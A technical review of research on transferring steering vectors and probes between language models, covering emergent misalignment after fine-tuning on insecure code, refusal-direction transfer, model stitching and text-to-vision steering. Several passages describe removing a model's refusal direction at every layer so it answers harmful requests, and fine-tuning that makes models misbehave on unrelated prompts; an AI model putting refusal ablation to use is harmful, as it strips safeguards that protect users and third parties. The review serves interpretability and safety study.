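*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, by Abdul Rafay Syed, studies emergent misalignment, in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code can start to misbehave on unrelated requests. Syed fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Ministral-3-3B on the same set of about 6,000 examples of insecure code, and measured misbehaviour by counting how many answers to 115 mostly non-programming prompts contained code or code-like text. The count rose from 4 in each original model to between 43 and 76 after fine-tuning.

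The steering vector is the fine-tuned model's mean activation on these prompts minus the original model's. Subtracting it in the model it came from reduced the number of answers with code by 21 to 51. In Qwen, Llama and Ministral, control directions of the same length changed the number by at most 2. In Gemma, one of four random directions had at least half the effect of the real vector. Fine-tuning Qwen on secure code produced no comparable direction, so the vector reflects what the models learned, not just that they were fine-tuned.

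Syed then fitted a ridge regression for each of the 12 ordered pairs of models and subtracted the translated vectors. Six of the 12 transfers reduced the number of answers with code, by 13 to 46 out of 115, or 11 to 40 percentage points. Syed reports the raw counts as "points". The table also gives recovery, calculated from the published counts, and lists the controls that had at least half of the transferred vector's effect. A mismatched direction is one from the wrong layer or the wrong source model.

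| Transfer | Answers with code, before and after | Recovery | Controls with at least half the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma to Qwen | 70, 27 | 113% | random, mismatched |
| Qwen to Llama | 79, 33 | 90% | random, orthogonal, mismatched |
| Qwen to Ministral | 55, 30 | 66% | random, orthogonal |
| Gemma to Ministral | 55, 35 | 53% | random, orthogonal, mismatched |
| Gemma to Llama | 79, 56 | 45% | random, orthogonal, mismatched |
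| Ministral to Llama | 82, 69 | 25% | random, orthogonal, mismatched |

The vectors transferred from Gemma to Qwen and from Qwen to Llama had about the same recovery as native ones. But in all six cases, a random direction, which contains no information about misalignment, had at least half the effect. If two models shared a misalignment direction and the mapping had found it, steering along it should have far more effect than steering equally strongly in a random direction, as it did within single models. A simpler explanation is that any large enough disturbance makes the target model stop writing code, in which case the source model may have contributed nothing useful.

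Syed concludes that transferred directions influence behaviour but are not specific, and advises developers against using them to correct models from other families. The paper states that random directions perform comparably to the transferred ones, but for each control it reports only whether the effect reached half of the real one. A control at 50% is therefore reported the same way as one at 100%, so up to half of the effect could be specific to the direction. The mismatched control is also ambiguous, because a vector from the wrong source model should work too if all four models shared a misalignment direction.

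The length of the vectors may explain much of the result. In Qwen, a random vector as long as the native vector changed at most 2 answers, while one as long as the vector from Gemma changed at least 22. Both directions were random, so the transferred vector was probably much longer than the native one, or Syed applied it at a higher strength. The transferred vector could have had the right direction but been applied too strongly for its direction to matter.

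Syed added the vector after the last layer, at the last token of the prompt, which also limits the conclusion. No later layer can process the vector there, so it can directly change only the first token of the answer. Many random vectors might change the answer's opening enough to steer it away from code. The experiment doesn't show whether adding a vector in the middle layers would have an equally unspecific effect.

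The six failures are also hard to interpret. Llama's vector changed no answers in any other model, and no transferred vector worked in Gemma. Syed describes Gemma and Qwen as "donors" and Llama as a "receiver", but some vectors may have been too short to have an effect. Every mapping used the same ridge penalty, λ = 1, which shrinks a vector more when the source model's activations are small.

### Comparing vectors at the same side effect

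Sadeghi and Becker compare directions at a fixed side effect, which they measure as

K = average of KL(p₀ ‖ p_T)

where p₀ and p_T are the model's next-token probabilities without and with steering, and the average runs over 200 neutral sentences. They steer at six strengths, record K and the steering effect at each, and estimate the effect at one fixed value of K, called the budget.

At low steering strengths, the side effect K grows with the square of the strength, so interpolation uses the square root of K. Suppose the budget for K is 0.0016, and two consecutive strengths give side effects of 0.0009 and 0.0025 and steering effects of 0.2 and 0.4. The square roots of the side effects are 0.03 and 0.05. The square root of the budget is 0.04, halfway between them, so the estimated steering effect is 0.3. A vector that is too long has no advantage, because it reaches the budget at a lower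 strength.

They used this method to transfer vectors and probes for truthfulness and sentiment among Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They learned the mappings from 12,800 neutral texts, and each probe and vector had its own transfer rule. They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

Across six ordered pairs of models and two concepts, transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the native probe's performance above chance, while transferred vectors kept 44% to 93% of the native vector's steering effect. The vector kept less than the probe in 11 of the 12 cases. For a third concept, "unknown", whose vector makes a model abstain, transferred probes kept 89% to 96% and transferred vectors kept 30% to 79%.

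Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker decided to call a role strongly shared if it kept at least 80% and weakly shared if it kept less than 50%. By those criteria, nine of the 12 cases are inconclusive, mostly because the steering figure fell between those thresholds. In one case, the models shared only the probe. In the two sentiment transfers into Qwen, they shared both the probe and the vector. The researchers therefore describe the gap between probes and vectors as a tendency.

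Part of the gap comes from the AUROC scale. Native probes were already close to perfect, which makes losses look small. If a native probe has an AUROC of 0.97 and the transferred one 0.90, the transferred probe keeps 0.40 / 0.47, or 85%, of the native probe's advantage over chance. It keeps only 68% of the distance between the two groups of scores, measured in standard deviations. By that second measure, Sadeghi and Becker's transferred probes kept 65% to 79% and still beat the vectors in 9 of 12 cases.

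The 12 cases are also not independent. With only three models, every pair shares its source or target with four other pairs, so an oddity in one model affects many of the results. The mappings predicted activations less well on texts about the concepts than on neutral text, so some of the steering loss may come from the anchor data instead of the models.

Vectors with equal side effects on neutral sentences may also differ in how much they disrupt the model elsewhere. The side-effect measure covers only the next token, not a whole answer, and the budgets were small. Sadeghi and Becker measured shifts in how strongly a model favours one answer or word over another, and these shifts may be too small to change what it writes. Their results are evidence about weak steering, while Syed's may reflect steering that was too strong.

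### Information that has little effect on behaviour

A translated direction can work as a probe but fail as a steering vector. Llama's translated misalignment direction distinguished the fine-tuned Qwen model's activations from those of the original with 75% accuracy, but subtracting it did not change the number of answers containing code.

Even within a single model, where no mapping is involved, a direction can work for detection on a new kind of fact but fail for steering. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) studies a direction for how authoritative a source in the prompt appears, which can influence whether the model follows that source. A direction found on facts about states detected authority almost perfectly on facts about countries, and vice versa, with an AUROC of at least 0.995. But steering with the direction from one kind of fact had almost no effect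 on choices about the other at any of the model's 28 layers (at most 0.038 on the paper's measure). A steering vector that fails in a second model may therefore fail for reasons unrelated to the difference between the models.

Usama and Chang found that removing shared information about correctness changed few answers. Even in their broader test, on 224 problems that at least 10 of the 14 models had solved, the removal changed only 3% to 7% of answers, depending on the model. They conclude that models make little use of most of what they have in common.

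However, they also intervened on single attention heads, the parts of a layer that gather information from other tokens. Intervening on the most influential heads changed 43% to 63% of answers in models with one type of attention and 20% in models with another. Information about correctness may therefore matter more in particular places than in the activation as a whole. But intervening on a head could also affect much besides that information, so these figures do not show how much influence it has.

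### Similar activations, but an effect in one pair of three

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, examined both similarity scores and generated text for the same three pairs of models: Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini, Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B, and Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B. The models in each pair had measurably similar activations, sharing 19% to 43% of nearest neighbours at middle layers. A small neural network trained to map activations from one model to the other picked the right question out of 20 held-out questions 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance.

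The final test transferred whole activations, not steering vectors. The source model processed a question, and the mapped activation replaced the target model's activation at the end of a prompt that contained only "Answer:". The target model then generated 25 tokens. A trial counted as a success if the target model's representation of this text was closer to the original question than to the other 19 questions. As a control, Cárdenas Piepereit inserted the activation for a wrong question.

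| Pair | Right question retrieved from activations | Success in generated text | Success with the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini | 45% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B | 50% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B | 45% | 0.0% | 3.3% |

Similarity therefore did not predict which transfer would affect the text. The one positive result is also fragile, with 7 successes in 30 trials and a corrected p-value of 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The 30 trials were three runs for each of ten questions, so as few as three questions could have produced all seven successes. When the transfer worked, it carried over a broad topic rather than the question itself. For example, an activation for "What is the square of 9?" led Phi-3-mini to write about the area of a triangle.

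The failures in Mistral-7B are weak evidence as well, because Cárdenas Piepereit did not insert Mistral's own activations for the same questions as a control. If those had failed too, the problem would lie in replacing a single activation in that model, not in the transfer. The mappings were also nonlinear, so the experiment does not directly test whether models share linear features.

### When native steering barely works

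*Cross-Architecture Steering Transfer in Language Models* (Agarwal, 2026) compared transferred vectors with native ones in 20 ordered pairs of models. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) reports that the average win rate in this comparison was 71.0% with transferred vectors, 68.0% with native ones, and 65.7% at baseline.

The transferred vectors appear to outperform the native ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). This does not show that the two kinds of vector are equally good, because the test was based on only five averages (four degrees of freedom) and could have detected only a large and consistent difference.

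The more serious problem is that the native vectors raised the win rate by just 2.3 percentage points. Recovery is 5.3 / 2.3, or 230%, but this ratio means little because the denominator is so small. Agarwal also chose the best steering strength separately for each pair, which raises the average even if a vector does nothing. For example, if a useless vector were tested at five strengths and each win rate had a random error of about 3 points, the best of the five would average about 3.5 points above the baseline.

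Armstrong and colleagues cite the same paper as finding that transfer succeeds for most concepts in models with more than about 1.7 billion parameters and gets worse below that size. The native effects are so small on average that it is hard to tell whether vectors transfer poorly to small models or small models are just hard to steer.

Even a strong native vector gives a misleading comparison if researchers test it at only one strength. Pinto demonstrated this by applying the same vectors to the same models in ordinary chat and in a setting where the model acts as an agent that calls tools. The usual comparison divides the effect in the agent setting by the effect in chat. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B, the vector was 10 times as effective in the agent setting as in chat at one strength and 0.84 times as effective at another. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio ranged from 0.07 to 1.11. In all five cases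 that Pinto could score, which setting responded more depended on the strength.

The main reason is that the effect levelled off at about the same height in both settings but began to rise at different strengths. Recovery is also a ratio of two effects, so it can likewise vary with strength when a vector is transferred between models. Suppose a native vector takes full effect at a strength of 10 and a transferred one at 20. Recovery might be close to zero at 10 and 100% at 25, although the vectors haven't changed. Measuring the whole curve would show that the transferred vector can produce the same full effect as the native one but needs twice the strength.

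### Why stitched models can work without shared information

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that a stitched network can work perfectly even when the two original networks do not represent similar things. Researchers have often used model stitching as evidence of such similarity.

One experiment used two image classifiers, one trained to recognise ten plain background colours and the other to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale. Both were frozen, and a linear layer was trained to connect the early part of the colour network to the later part of the digit network. The training images for this layer were coloured squares with no digit in them, and each colour was labelled with a digit, such as 0 for red. The digit network was 99.0% accurate on its own task, and the stitched network was 100% accurate on the squares. The two networks were therefore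 compatible by the usual standard for stitching, even though the colour network had never received an image of a digit.

The researchers then replaced the first network's outputs with random data. They drew ten random vectors, one for each class, added noise to make thousands of examples, and stitched these into a digit classifier just as successfully. This works because the connecting layer only has to move each of the ten clusters to a place that the later layers classify as one of the digits, whatever the clusters represent. Smith and colleagues obtained similar results with harder tasks, including stitching between networks trained on photographs and on birdsong.

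Their criticism applies less directly to the mappings used for steering vectors. These mappings have to match the target's activations on the same text, so they can't pair red with 0 just because that gives the right output. But if the anchor texts fall into two tight groups, such as harmful and harmless requests, a mapping has much of the same freedom.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes the problem to the standard stitching method, which ignores each network's invariances, the changes in its input that make no difference to it. For instance, colour should make no difference to a digit classifier trained on digits in random colours.

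Training a stitch on the final output is too forgiving, but the paper also warns that training it to match activations directly can be too strict, because this penalises errors in directions that the later layers ignore. As a compromise, it proposes training the stitch so that all the following layers, up to the one before the output, behave as they normally do. The warning fits the results of Sudakov and colleagues, in which steering could still succeed when activations were predicted poorly.

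### Controls for a convincing transfer

A successful transfer can have several explanations other than a shared direction, and each calls for a different test.

| Other explanation | Test that could rule it out |
|---|---|
| Any push of that size would have the same effect | Several random directions, compared at the same side effect |
| The mapping turns any input into an effective vector | A random source direction and a vector for an unrelated concept, both sent through the mapping |
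| The mapping reproduces the target's own vector | Anchor texts chosen without regard to the concept, or pairs shuffled within each group |
| The researchers picked a favourable strength | A strength set in advance, or results at every strength |
| The vector favours one answer regardless of the question | Questions on which that answer is wrong |
| The result is luck | Repeated runs, and intervals that allow for models appearing in several pairs |

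Testing transfer first requires a native vector that works. Armstrong and colleagues counted a model as a target for refusal only if it refused at least half of harmful prompts without steering and its own vector raised refusals of harmless prompts by at least 30 percentage points. When added, their random and mapped random directions recovered on average at most 1% of the native vector's effect. Refusal therefore differs from the code in Syed's experiment, where adding a random direction was often enough.

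If researchers tune the steering strength for the transferred vector but not for the controls, the transferred vector has more chances to succeed. One solution is to use the strength that works best for the target model's native vector throughout, as Sudakov and colleagues did in one version of their refusal test. This prevents favourable tuning but may underrate a vector that would work at a higher strength, so results over a range of strengths are more informative.

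A vector that outperforms every random direction may still not have the effect its name suggests. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) takes interventions meant to correct a model's reasoning and tests them on rules the model already applies correctly. It finds that they often just push the model towards one label everywhere. The same check would suit transferred vectors scored on two-choice questions. For example, a truthfulness vector that raises the score by favouring "no" should lower it on questions where the correct answer is "yes".

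The pairs are not independent because each model appears in many of them. Eleven models give 110 ordered pairs, and one unusual model affects 20 of them. Armstrong and colleagues therefore calculated their uncertainty by resampling models instead of pairs, which made the intervals two to three times wider.

Failed transfers need controls as well. A failure is evidence against shared features only if the native vector works at the same layer and in the same test, the transferred vector is long enough to have an effect, and the mapping is accurate on texts that involve the concept. Cárdenas Piepereit did not test the first condition, and Syed's transferred vectors may have been too short to meet the second.

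## How the data used to fit the mapping decide what transfers

If the anchor texts hardly vary along a steering vector's direction, the mapping fails to transfer the vector. Anchor texts about the behaviour being steered avoid this problem, but the mapping may then just reproduce the target model's own vector. Armstrong and colleagues tested the effect of anchor texts by passing the same vectors through mappings fitted on different texts. They conclude that the anchor data matter far more than the models' families or sizes, and that poor anchor data explain a failure they had reported earlier.

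### The same vectors through different mappings

The experiment covers all 110 ordered pairs of eleven chat models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each mapping is a ridge regression, with the penalty that gave the best predictions on texts left out of the fit. The team transferred three directions, all built from differences of means. They used the refusal direction to steer the target model, and the other two only to read its activations. The correctness direction is the average activation on questions followed by the right answer, minus the average on the same questions followed by wrong answers. For a multiple-choice question, the predicted answer is the option whose activation lies furthest along this direction. The sentiment direction is used to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

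The basic anchor data were 5,400 ordinary questions from nine collections, on subjects such as mathematics, law and programming. For each direction, the team added related prompts: 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions for refusal, the answer options of 200 questions per test for correctness, and 256 reviews for sentiment. The mapping received no labels, and the team had not used any of the added prompts to build or test the direction. The table shows average recovery over five runs with freshly drawn prompts (one run for the row with only the added prompts). For sentiment it shows accuracy, which was 89.5% for the native direction.

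| Anchor data | Refusal | Correctness, ARC | Correctness, TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 82% |
| Ordinary questions and added prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | 90% |
| Added prompts alone | 101% | 87% | 99% | 89% |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 89% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) alone | 2% | −66% | 15% | 58% |

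ARC consists of school science questions, and TruthfulQA of questions about common misconceptions. The baseline for both is picking the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. Recovery is the translated direction's gain over this baseline divided by the native direction's gain, so a negative figure means that the translated direction did worse than the baseline.

For refusal, adding only 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the ordinary questions was enough to reach 102% recovery. Correctness improved more gradually, and the ARC result shows that anchor texts on the right subject may not be enough. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC without answers, but the correctness direction applies to a question paired with a possible answer.

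The 54% recovery is good evidence that the models share something relevant to refusal. The mapping was fitted only on ordinary questions, so it could not have picked up the target's response to harmful requests, and random directions recovered at most 1%. A nonlinear mapping fitted on the same questions also recovered 54%, so linearity does not explain the shortfall. Recovery was similar within model families (58%) and across them (53%), so a shared origin is unlikely to explain the success. Recovery varied much more with the target model, from 12% for Qwen2.5-7B to 81% for Gemma-2-2B.

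With the added prompts, even large differences in model size had little effect on transfer. A refusal direction from Llama-3.2-1B recovered 101% in Llama-3.1-70B, and the reverse transfer recovered 96%.

Armstrong and colleagues also removed the refusal direction from every layer to make models answer harmful requests. The translated direction recovered 71% of the effect of the target's own direction with ordinary questions and 82% with the added prompts. A direction estimated at one layer may not fit the others, so they translated a separate one for each layer, using the added prompts alone. This recovered 101% of the effect of the target's own layer-by-layer directions.

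### The coverage score

The ridge formula shows how a mapping can lose a vector. Suppose that t = W s + b, plus random noise, holds both for the anchor texts and for the texts that produced the vector v. The native vector is then W v, apart from noise. Substituting the relation into M = T Sᵀ (S Sᵀ + λI)⁻¹ gives, on average over the noise,

M v = W v′, where v′ = S Sᵀ (S Sᵀ + λI)⁻¹ v

The mapping therefore translates a shrunken vector, v′, instead of v. Along each main direction of the anchor data, v′ keeps a share q / (q + λ) of v, where q is the sum of the squared anchor activations along that direction, after centring. The coverage score is the share of the vector's length that remains:

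c = ‖v′‖ / ‖v‖

For example, the vector (1, 1)/√2 has length 1. If the penalty is 1 and the anchors' sums of squares are 99 for the first coordinate and 0 for the second, the mapping preserves 99/100 of the vector's first coordinate and none of its second. The result is (0.70, 0), so c = 0.70. If added texts raise the second sum to 9, the mapping preserves 9/10 of the second coordinate. The result is then (0.70, 0.64), and c = 0.95.

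Armstrong and colleagues prove that the angle θ between the average translated vector and the average native one satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ √(1 − c²), with κ = ‖W‖ ‖v‖ / ‖W v‖

Here ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. The proof uses the fact that the part of v lost to shrinkage is at most √(1 − c²) times as long as v, and that W stretches this part by a factor of at most ‖W‖.

Two pairs of models with the same score can still have very different errors. Suppose c = 0.70. If model B holds (−y, 3x) whenever A holds (x, y), the native vector points along (−1, 3) and the translated vector points along (0, 1), 18 degrees away. If B holds (−3y, x) instead, the native vector points along (−3, 1) and the translated vector still points along (0, 1), 72 degrees away. The bound is 73 degrees in both cases. Raising c to 0.95 lowers the bound to 26 degrees and both actual errors to below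 2 degrees.

The next table compares the average coverage score with recovery for refusal and ARC.

| Anchor data | Refusal: c | Refusal: recovery | ARC: c | ARC: recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K alone | 0.46 | 2% | 0.31 | −65% |
| Ordinary questions | 0.88 | 54% | 0.58 | 16% |
| With the fewest added prompts | 0.97 | 103% | 0.65 | 43% |
| With similar prompts from other datasets | 0.96 | 88% | 0.77 | 73% |
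| With all added prompts | 0.995 | 102% | 0.83 | 88% |

Over more than 16,000 runs, the score's rank correlation with recovery was 0.67 for refusal, about 0.7 for the two correctness tests and 0.45 for sentiment. This is weaker evidence than the same number of independent runs would give. The 3,500 refusal runs consist of 100 pairs of models, seven sets of anchor data and five repetitions, so the refusal correlation mainly reflects differences among the seven sets. Among the mappings fitted on ordinary questions, the score did not predict which pairs would transfer refusal well, with a correlation of −0.05.

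The score needed for good recovery also varies between vectors. An average score of 0.64 went with 77% recovery on TruthfulQA, while refusal runs scoring below 0.8 recovered only 4%. A low score is a useful warning, but researchers cannot tell how high it must be for a new vector without testing similar ones. A more direct measure is how well the mapping predicts the target's activations on the prompts that define the vector, and it predicted recovery about as well.

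The proposition assumes that one linear relation covers both the anchor texts and the vector's texts, so it cannot show that two models share such a relation. The added prompts would also improve recovery if the models were related differently in each region, because the mapping would then be fitted to the relation in the new texts' region. The team's other checks suggest that one linear relation is a reasonable approximation where there are data. Mappings fitted separately to neighbourhoods of similar texts usually predicted activations worse than one mapping for all texts, and at best slightly better.

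### The earlier failure between subjects

In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) found that mappings fitted on one subject failed on another. For 20 pairs of models, they fitted mappings on 200 questions from either TruthfulQA or GSM8K. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average activation. On new questions from the same dataset, R² averaged 0.34 for TruthfulQA and 0.26 for GSM8K. It fell to −3.83 when they tested TruthfulQA mappings on GSM8K, and to −1.73 when they tested GSM8K mappings on TruthfulQA. Every pair failed in both directions, and the researchers conclude that verbal and mathematical reasoning occupy orthogonal parts of activation space.

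The later study repeated the test with 600 questions from each of nine collections and a tuned penalty. Mappings fitted on a single collection had an average R² of 0.48 on that collection and −1.94 on the other eight, so the first study's small sample and fixed penalty had not caused the failure. But one mapping fitted on all nine collections averaged 0.47, almost matching the nine separate mappings on their own collections. Armstrong and colleagues now describe the original result as a failure to extrapolate beyond the anchor data.

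The very negative scores probably come largely from differences between the subjects' average activations. R² compares a mapping's errors with the errors from always predicting the new subject's average, and the mapping was fitted without data from that subject. Suppose activations within a subject have a variance of 1 and the two subjects' averages are 2 apart. A mapping that always predicts the old average then has an R² of 1 − (4 + 1)/1 = −4. In the later study, even mappings fitted on mismatched texts from all nine collections, which gave them no real relationship to learn, scored −1.44.

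The GSM8K mapping recovered only 2% of refusal steering, which is stronger evidence of failure than a negative R². A negative R² can come from an error in the average activation, which cancels when one activation is subtracted from another to make a steering vector, so it doesn't show that steering vectors would fail. It also doesn't show that a mapping reverses directions, although the first paper suggests this for its worst case.

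The two explanations are also compatible. If a model represents mathematics and refusal along mostly different directions, mathematics questions will cover the refusal direction poorly. The later result only means that when a mapping fitted on one subject fails on another, we can't infer that the two models disagree about the second subject.

*Thinking in Different Spaces* also tested behaviour by blending a mapped activation from one model into a second model as the second answered questions. On average, this corrected about 25% of the questions that only the first model had answered correctly. That average uses the best of 128 combinations of layers and strengths for each model pair, so a typical combination would correct fewer. R² was almost uncorrelated with the correction rate (−0.07), so even a good fit within a subject would not guarantee successful steering.

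### Other failures that coverage might explain

Sadeghi and Becker provide the closest independent comparison because they fitted their mappings only on neutral text. Their recoveries ranged from 44% to 93%. The mappings had an R² of 0.48 to 0.70 on neutral text, but only 0.13 to 0.26 on texts about truthfulness and 0.23 to 0.47 on texts about sentiment. Steering also transferred better for sentiment, with an average recovery of 75% versus 58% for truthfulness.

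Poor coverage would produce that difference. Within each concept, however, a better fit did not mean better steering. For truthfulness, the mapping from Llama to Gemma had the best fit but the lowest recovery. Adding texts about the two concepts to the anchor data would test whether coverage caused the losses, but Sadeghi and Becker did not do this.

Coverage could also explain why Chen and colleagues transferred vectors for common languages better than vectors for rare ones, and why Huang and colleagues' vectors for happiness and fear became weaker when the mapping was fitted to texts about another concept. Nobody has computed the coverage score for these experiments or repeated them with more suitable texts.

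Some results are harder to explain by poor coverage in the fitting data. In Syed's experiment, random directions worked about as well as the translated ones, but poor coverage would only make the translated ones worse. One of Sudakov and colleagues' refusal vectors failed with one mapping method but worked with another that used the same anchor data. Agarwal's weak results in small models may also have another cause, since refusal recovery was 97% and 102% in Armstrong and colleagues' two smallest target models. Better coverage also cannot help when the target model has no corresponding direction.

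Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, had some success transferring refusal vectors using only 300 general prompts as anchors. They described each source model's vector by its cosine similarities to that model's anchor activations, then averaged these descriptions over four models. To build a vector for a fifth model, they used the average to weight that model's anchor activations. In Mistral-7B, switching from strongly negative to strongly positive steering raised refusals by 22 to 46 percentage points on three sets of prompts, while a random direction had almost no effect. General anchors can therefore transfer part of a refusal vector, as the 54% result also shows.

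Apart from rescaling, their procedure multiplies the vector by T Sᵀ and omits the inverse in the ridge formula. Ridge regression with an extremely large penalty would give the same direction, so the method favours directions along which the anchors vary most. This may be why Gemma-2-9B was an outlier. Classifiers trained on the other models identified which of ten behaviours a prompt involved with 16% accuracy in Gemma and 83% on average in the rest. Gemma's representations are unlikely to be the cause, because refusal vectors transferred well to every Gemma model that Armstrong and colleagues tested once they had added suitable prompts.

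### Translating a direction or rebuilding it

The prompts that make a transfer succeed might be enough to build the direction in the target without a source model. Armstrong and colleagues tested this by using the same prompts to transfer the direction and to build it directly in the target. To build it without labels, they used the direction along which the activations varied most. The table shows recovery over four of the five runs. For sentiment, it shows the difference in accuracy from the native direction, in percentage points.

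| Direction | Prompts in the target | Translated | Rebuilt without labels | Rebuilt with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 16 harmful, 16 harmless | 103% | 92% | 97% |
| Correctness, ARC | 10 questions | 44% | −76% | 70% |
| Correctness, ARC | 200 questions | 88% | −14% | 109% |
| Correctness, TruthfulQA | 200 questions | 98% | 86% | 101% |
| Sentiment | 10 reviews | −3.6 | −22.3 | −12.7 |
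| Sentiment | 256 reviews | +0.8 | −22.3 | +1.6 |

The team acknowledges that translating a refusal vector has no advantage over computing one directly in the target model, because anyone who can choose 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts already has the labels needed to compute a difference of means.

They still take the successful transfer as evidence that the same mechanism exists in both models. The 102% result is weaker evidence for this than the 54% result. The added prompts form two groups, so the mapping may simply reproduce the target's own refusal direction. This could happen even if the source model only distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones and does not use that distinction to decide whether to refuse.

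The controls do not rule this out, because the team sent random source directions only through the mapping fitted on ordinary questions. The mapping that produced the 102% result needs the same test, since some random directions came close to the target's refusal direction in Bosco and Srinivasan's experiment.

Translation is more useful in practice for correctness and sentiment, where the direction was not found from the target's unlabelled activations alone. The paper claims that translated directions outperform "anything the target's unlabeled representations yield", but it tested only one way of finding a direction without labels. Translation also saves only a modest amount of labelling. A direction built from 25 labelled ARC questions recovered 86%, about as much as the one translated with 200 unlabelled questions. For sentiment, 50 labelled reviews were enough to match translation.

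### Settings that still depend on the target's labels

No translated direction used labels from the target model, but the experiment used them to choose the steering settings. The team used native refusal vectors to set the steering strength for each target and the layer for Qwen2.5-72B. A developer without a native vector would have to find both settings some other way.

The headline figures of 54% and 102% also depend on the choice of steering strength. In one run measured over the whole range of strengths, the gap was smaller, with recovery of 67% using ordinary questions and 95% using all the added prompts. Using only a few added prompts also carries some risk. With 16 of each kind, recovery was at least 80% of the native effect in 97% of runs, but only 44% in the weakest run.

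When suitable prompts are not available, choosing the source model carefully helps. The team replaced the target's activations on ordinary questions with activations mapped from each source, and measured how much the target's next-token predictions changed. Using the source that changed them least raised average refusal recovery from 54% to 67%. The best source in hindsight would have given 80%.

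The study is a recent preprint that no other group appears to have replicated or replied to. The team found that adding prompts raises recovery to about 100%, but showed this only for refusal, because they never used the correctness and sentiment directions to steer.

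## Steering experiments between language and vision models

The platonic representation hypothesis predicts that networks' representations converge even when the networks are trained on different kinds of data. Steering a vision model with a vector from a language model should therefore be a harder test of the hypothesis than any transfer between two language models. But most of the experiments are easier than they look, because the target model contains a language model or was trained on images paired with text.

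### Text-derived vectors in models built on a language model

The simplest case, moving a steering vector from a language model to a vision-language model built from it, needs no mapping. Developers often build a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, by extending an existing language model. An image encoder turns the picture into a grid of vectors, one for each patch, and a small network converts these to the language model's width. The language model then processes them together with the tokens of the question. Further training adjusts the language model's existing weights, so the new model keeps the old one's coordinates, as a fine-tuned version does.

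In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) steered three vision-language models with vectors from the language models they were built on. They first took a feature for "red" from a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B and added it to the representations of image patches in PaliGemma2-10B, which is built on Gemma-2-9B. The image was plain yellow-orange. As they increased the steering strength, the model's top colour word changed to "orange" and then to "red".

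The main experiment tried to improve the models' answers to questions about where objects are. The steering vector was the average activation on words that express a spatial relationship, minus the average on other words in the same sentences. The team chose the layer and strength using several hundred questions from the CV-Bench benchmark, then tested those settings on another 150. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each place they added the vector.

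| Model | No steering | Question only | Image only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 76.0 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 79.3 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 83.3 |
| Idefics3-8B | 73.3 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 80.7 |

Adding the vector to the question's tokens raised accuracy by 6 points on average, but adding it to the image patches raised it by less than 2 points (fewer than three of 150 questions). Most of the benefit therefore came from changing how the models processed the words. For counting, no version gained more than 3.3 points.

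The vectors also raised accuracy on five other datasets by an average of 7.6 points, without new tuning of the layer or strength. The best of 30 prompts that asked the model to reason carefully raised it by 1.0 point. Much of the vectors' average gain comes from Idefics3's result on CLEVR, a dataset of questions about pictures of simple shapes, where accuracy rose from 59.8% to 94.0%. Without that result, the average gain is 5.7 points. The unsteered model had done better on Super-CLEVR (66.5%), which is supposed to be harder, so the vector may have corrected something other than poor counting.

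The effect is not very specific either. A vector for objects' attributes also improved answers about spatial relationships, and the main comparison is with prompts rather than random vectors. Gan and colleagues do show that a language model's directions can remain usable after training on images. This is not evidence for or against the platonic representation hypothesis, because the two models started from the same weights. The team acknowledges that the method works only if the vision-language model contains a language model.

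### Text and image directions inside one model

Even a single model may use different directions to represent the same content in text and images. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma4-12B-it addition and subtraction problems, either as text or as a picture of the text. For each format and operation, they searched the residual stream for 22 directions that control the answer. Replacing the model's values along those directions with values from a problem whose answer is 71 should make it write 71 when it would otherwise have written 52.

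The next experiments used directions found for text on images, and vice versa, keeping the operation the same. Direct reuse recovered 53.2% of the native directions' effect. Rotating the changes raised recovery to 71.8%, and adding a single scaling factor raised it to 91.4%. An unrestricted linear mapping reached 96.3%, while a random rotation did not work. The step from one number to another was about 0.65 times as long for images as for text.

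The 91.4% result shows that the numbers have nearly the same arrangement in both sets of directions. The rotated version didn't find the image directions from text alone, though, because the team had already learned them from images and fitted the rotation on arithmetic problems. Direct reuse worked worse from text to images than from images to text (33.4% against 57.7%, including pairs that changed the operation). This might help explain why Gan and colleagues' text vectors did so little when they added them to image patches, although Juan and colleagues intervened at the end of the prompt rather than on the patches.

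Two formats could look alike just before the answer only because the model is about to write the same digit. To test this, Juan and colleagues separated the 13 directions that have no direct effect on the digit scores from the 9 that do. They chose pairs of answers with the same first digit and swapped the values along those 13 directions. The first digit stayed the same, but the next digit changed to the intended one in 77.6% of cases. The model therefore represents the whole number before writing it. This is good evidence of a shared structure for text and images, but it comes from a network trained on both, and mostly from a task with very regular content.

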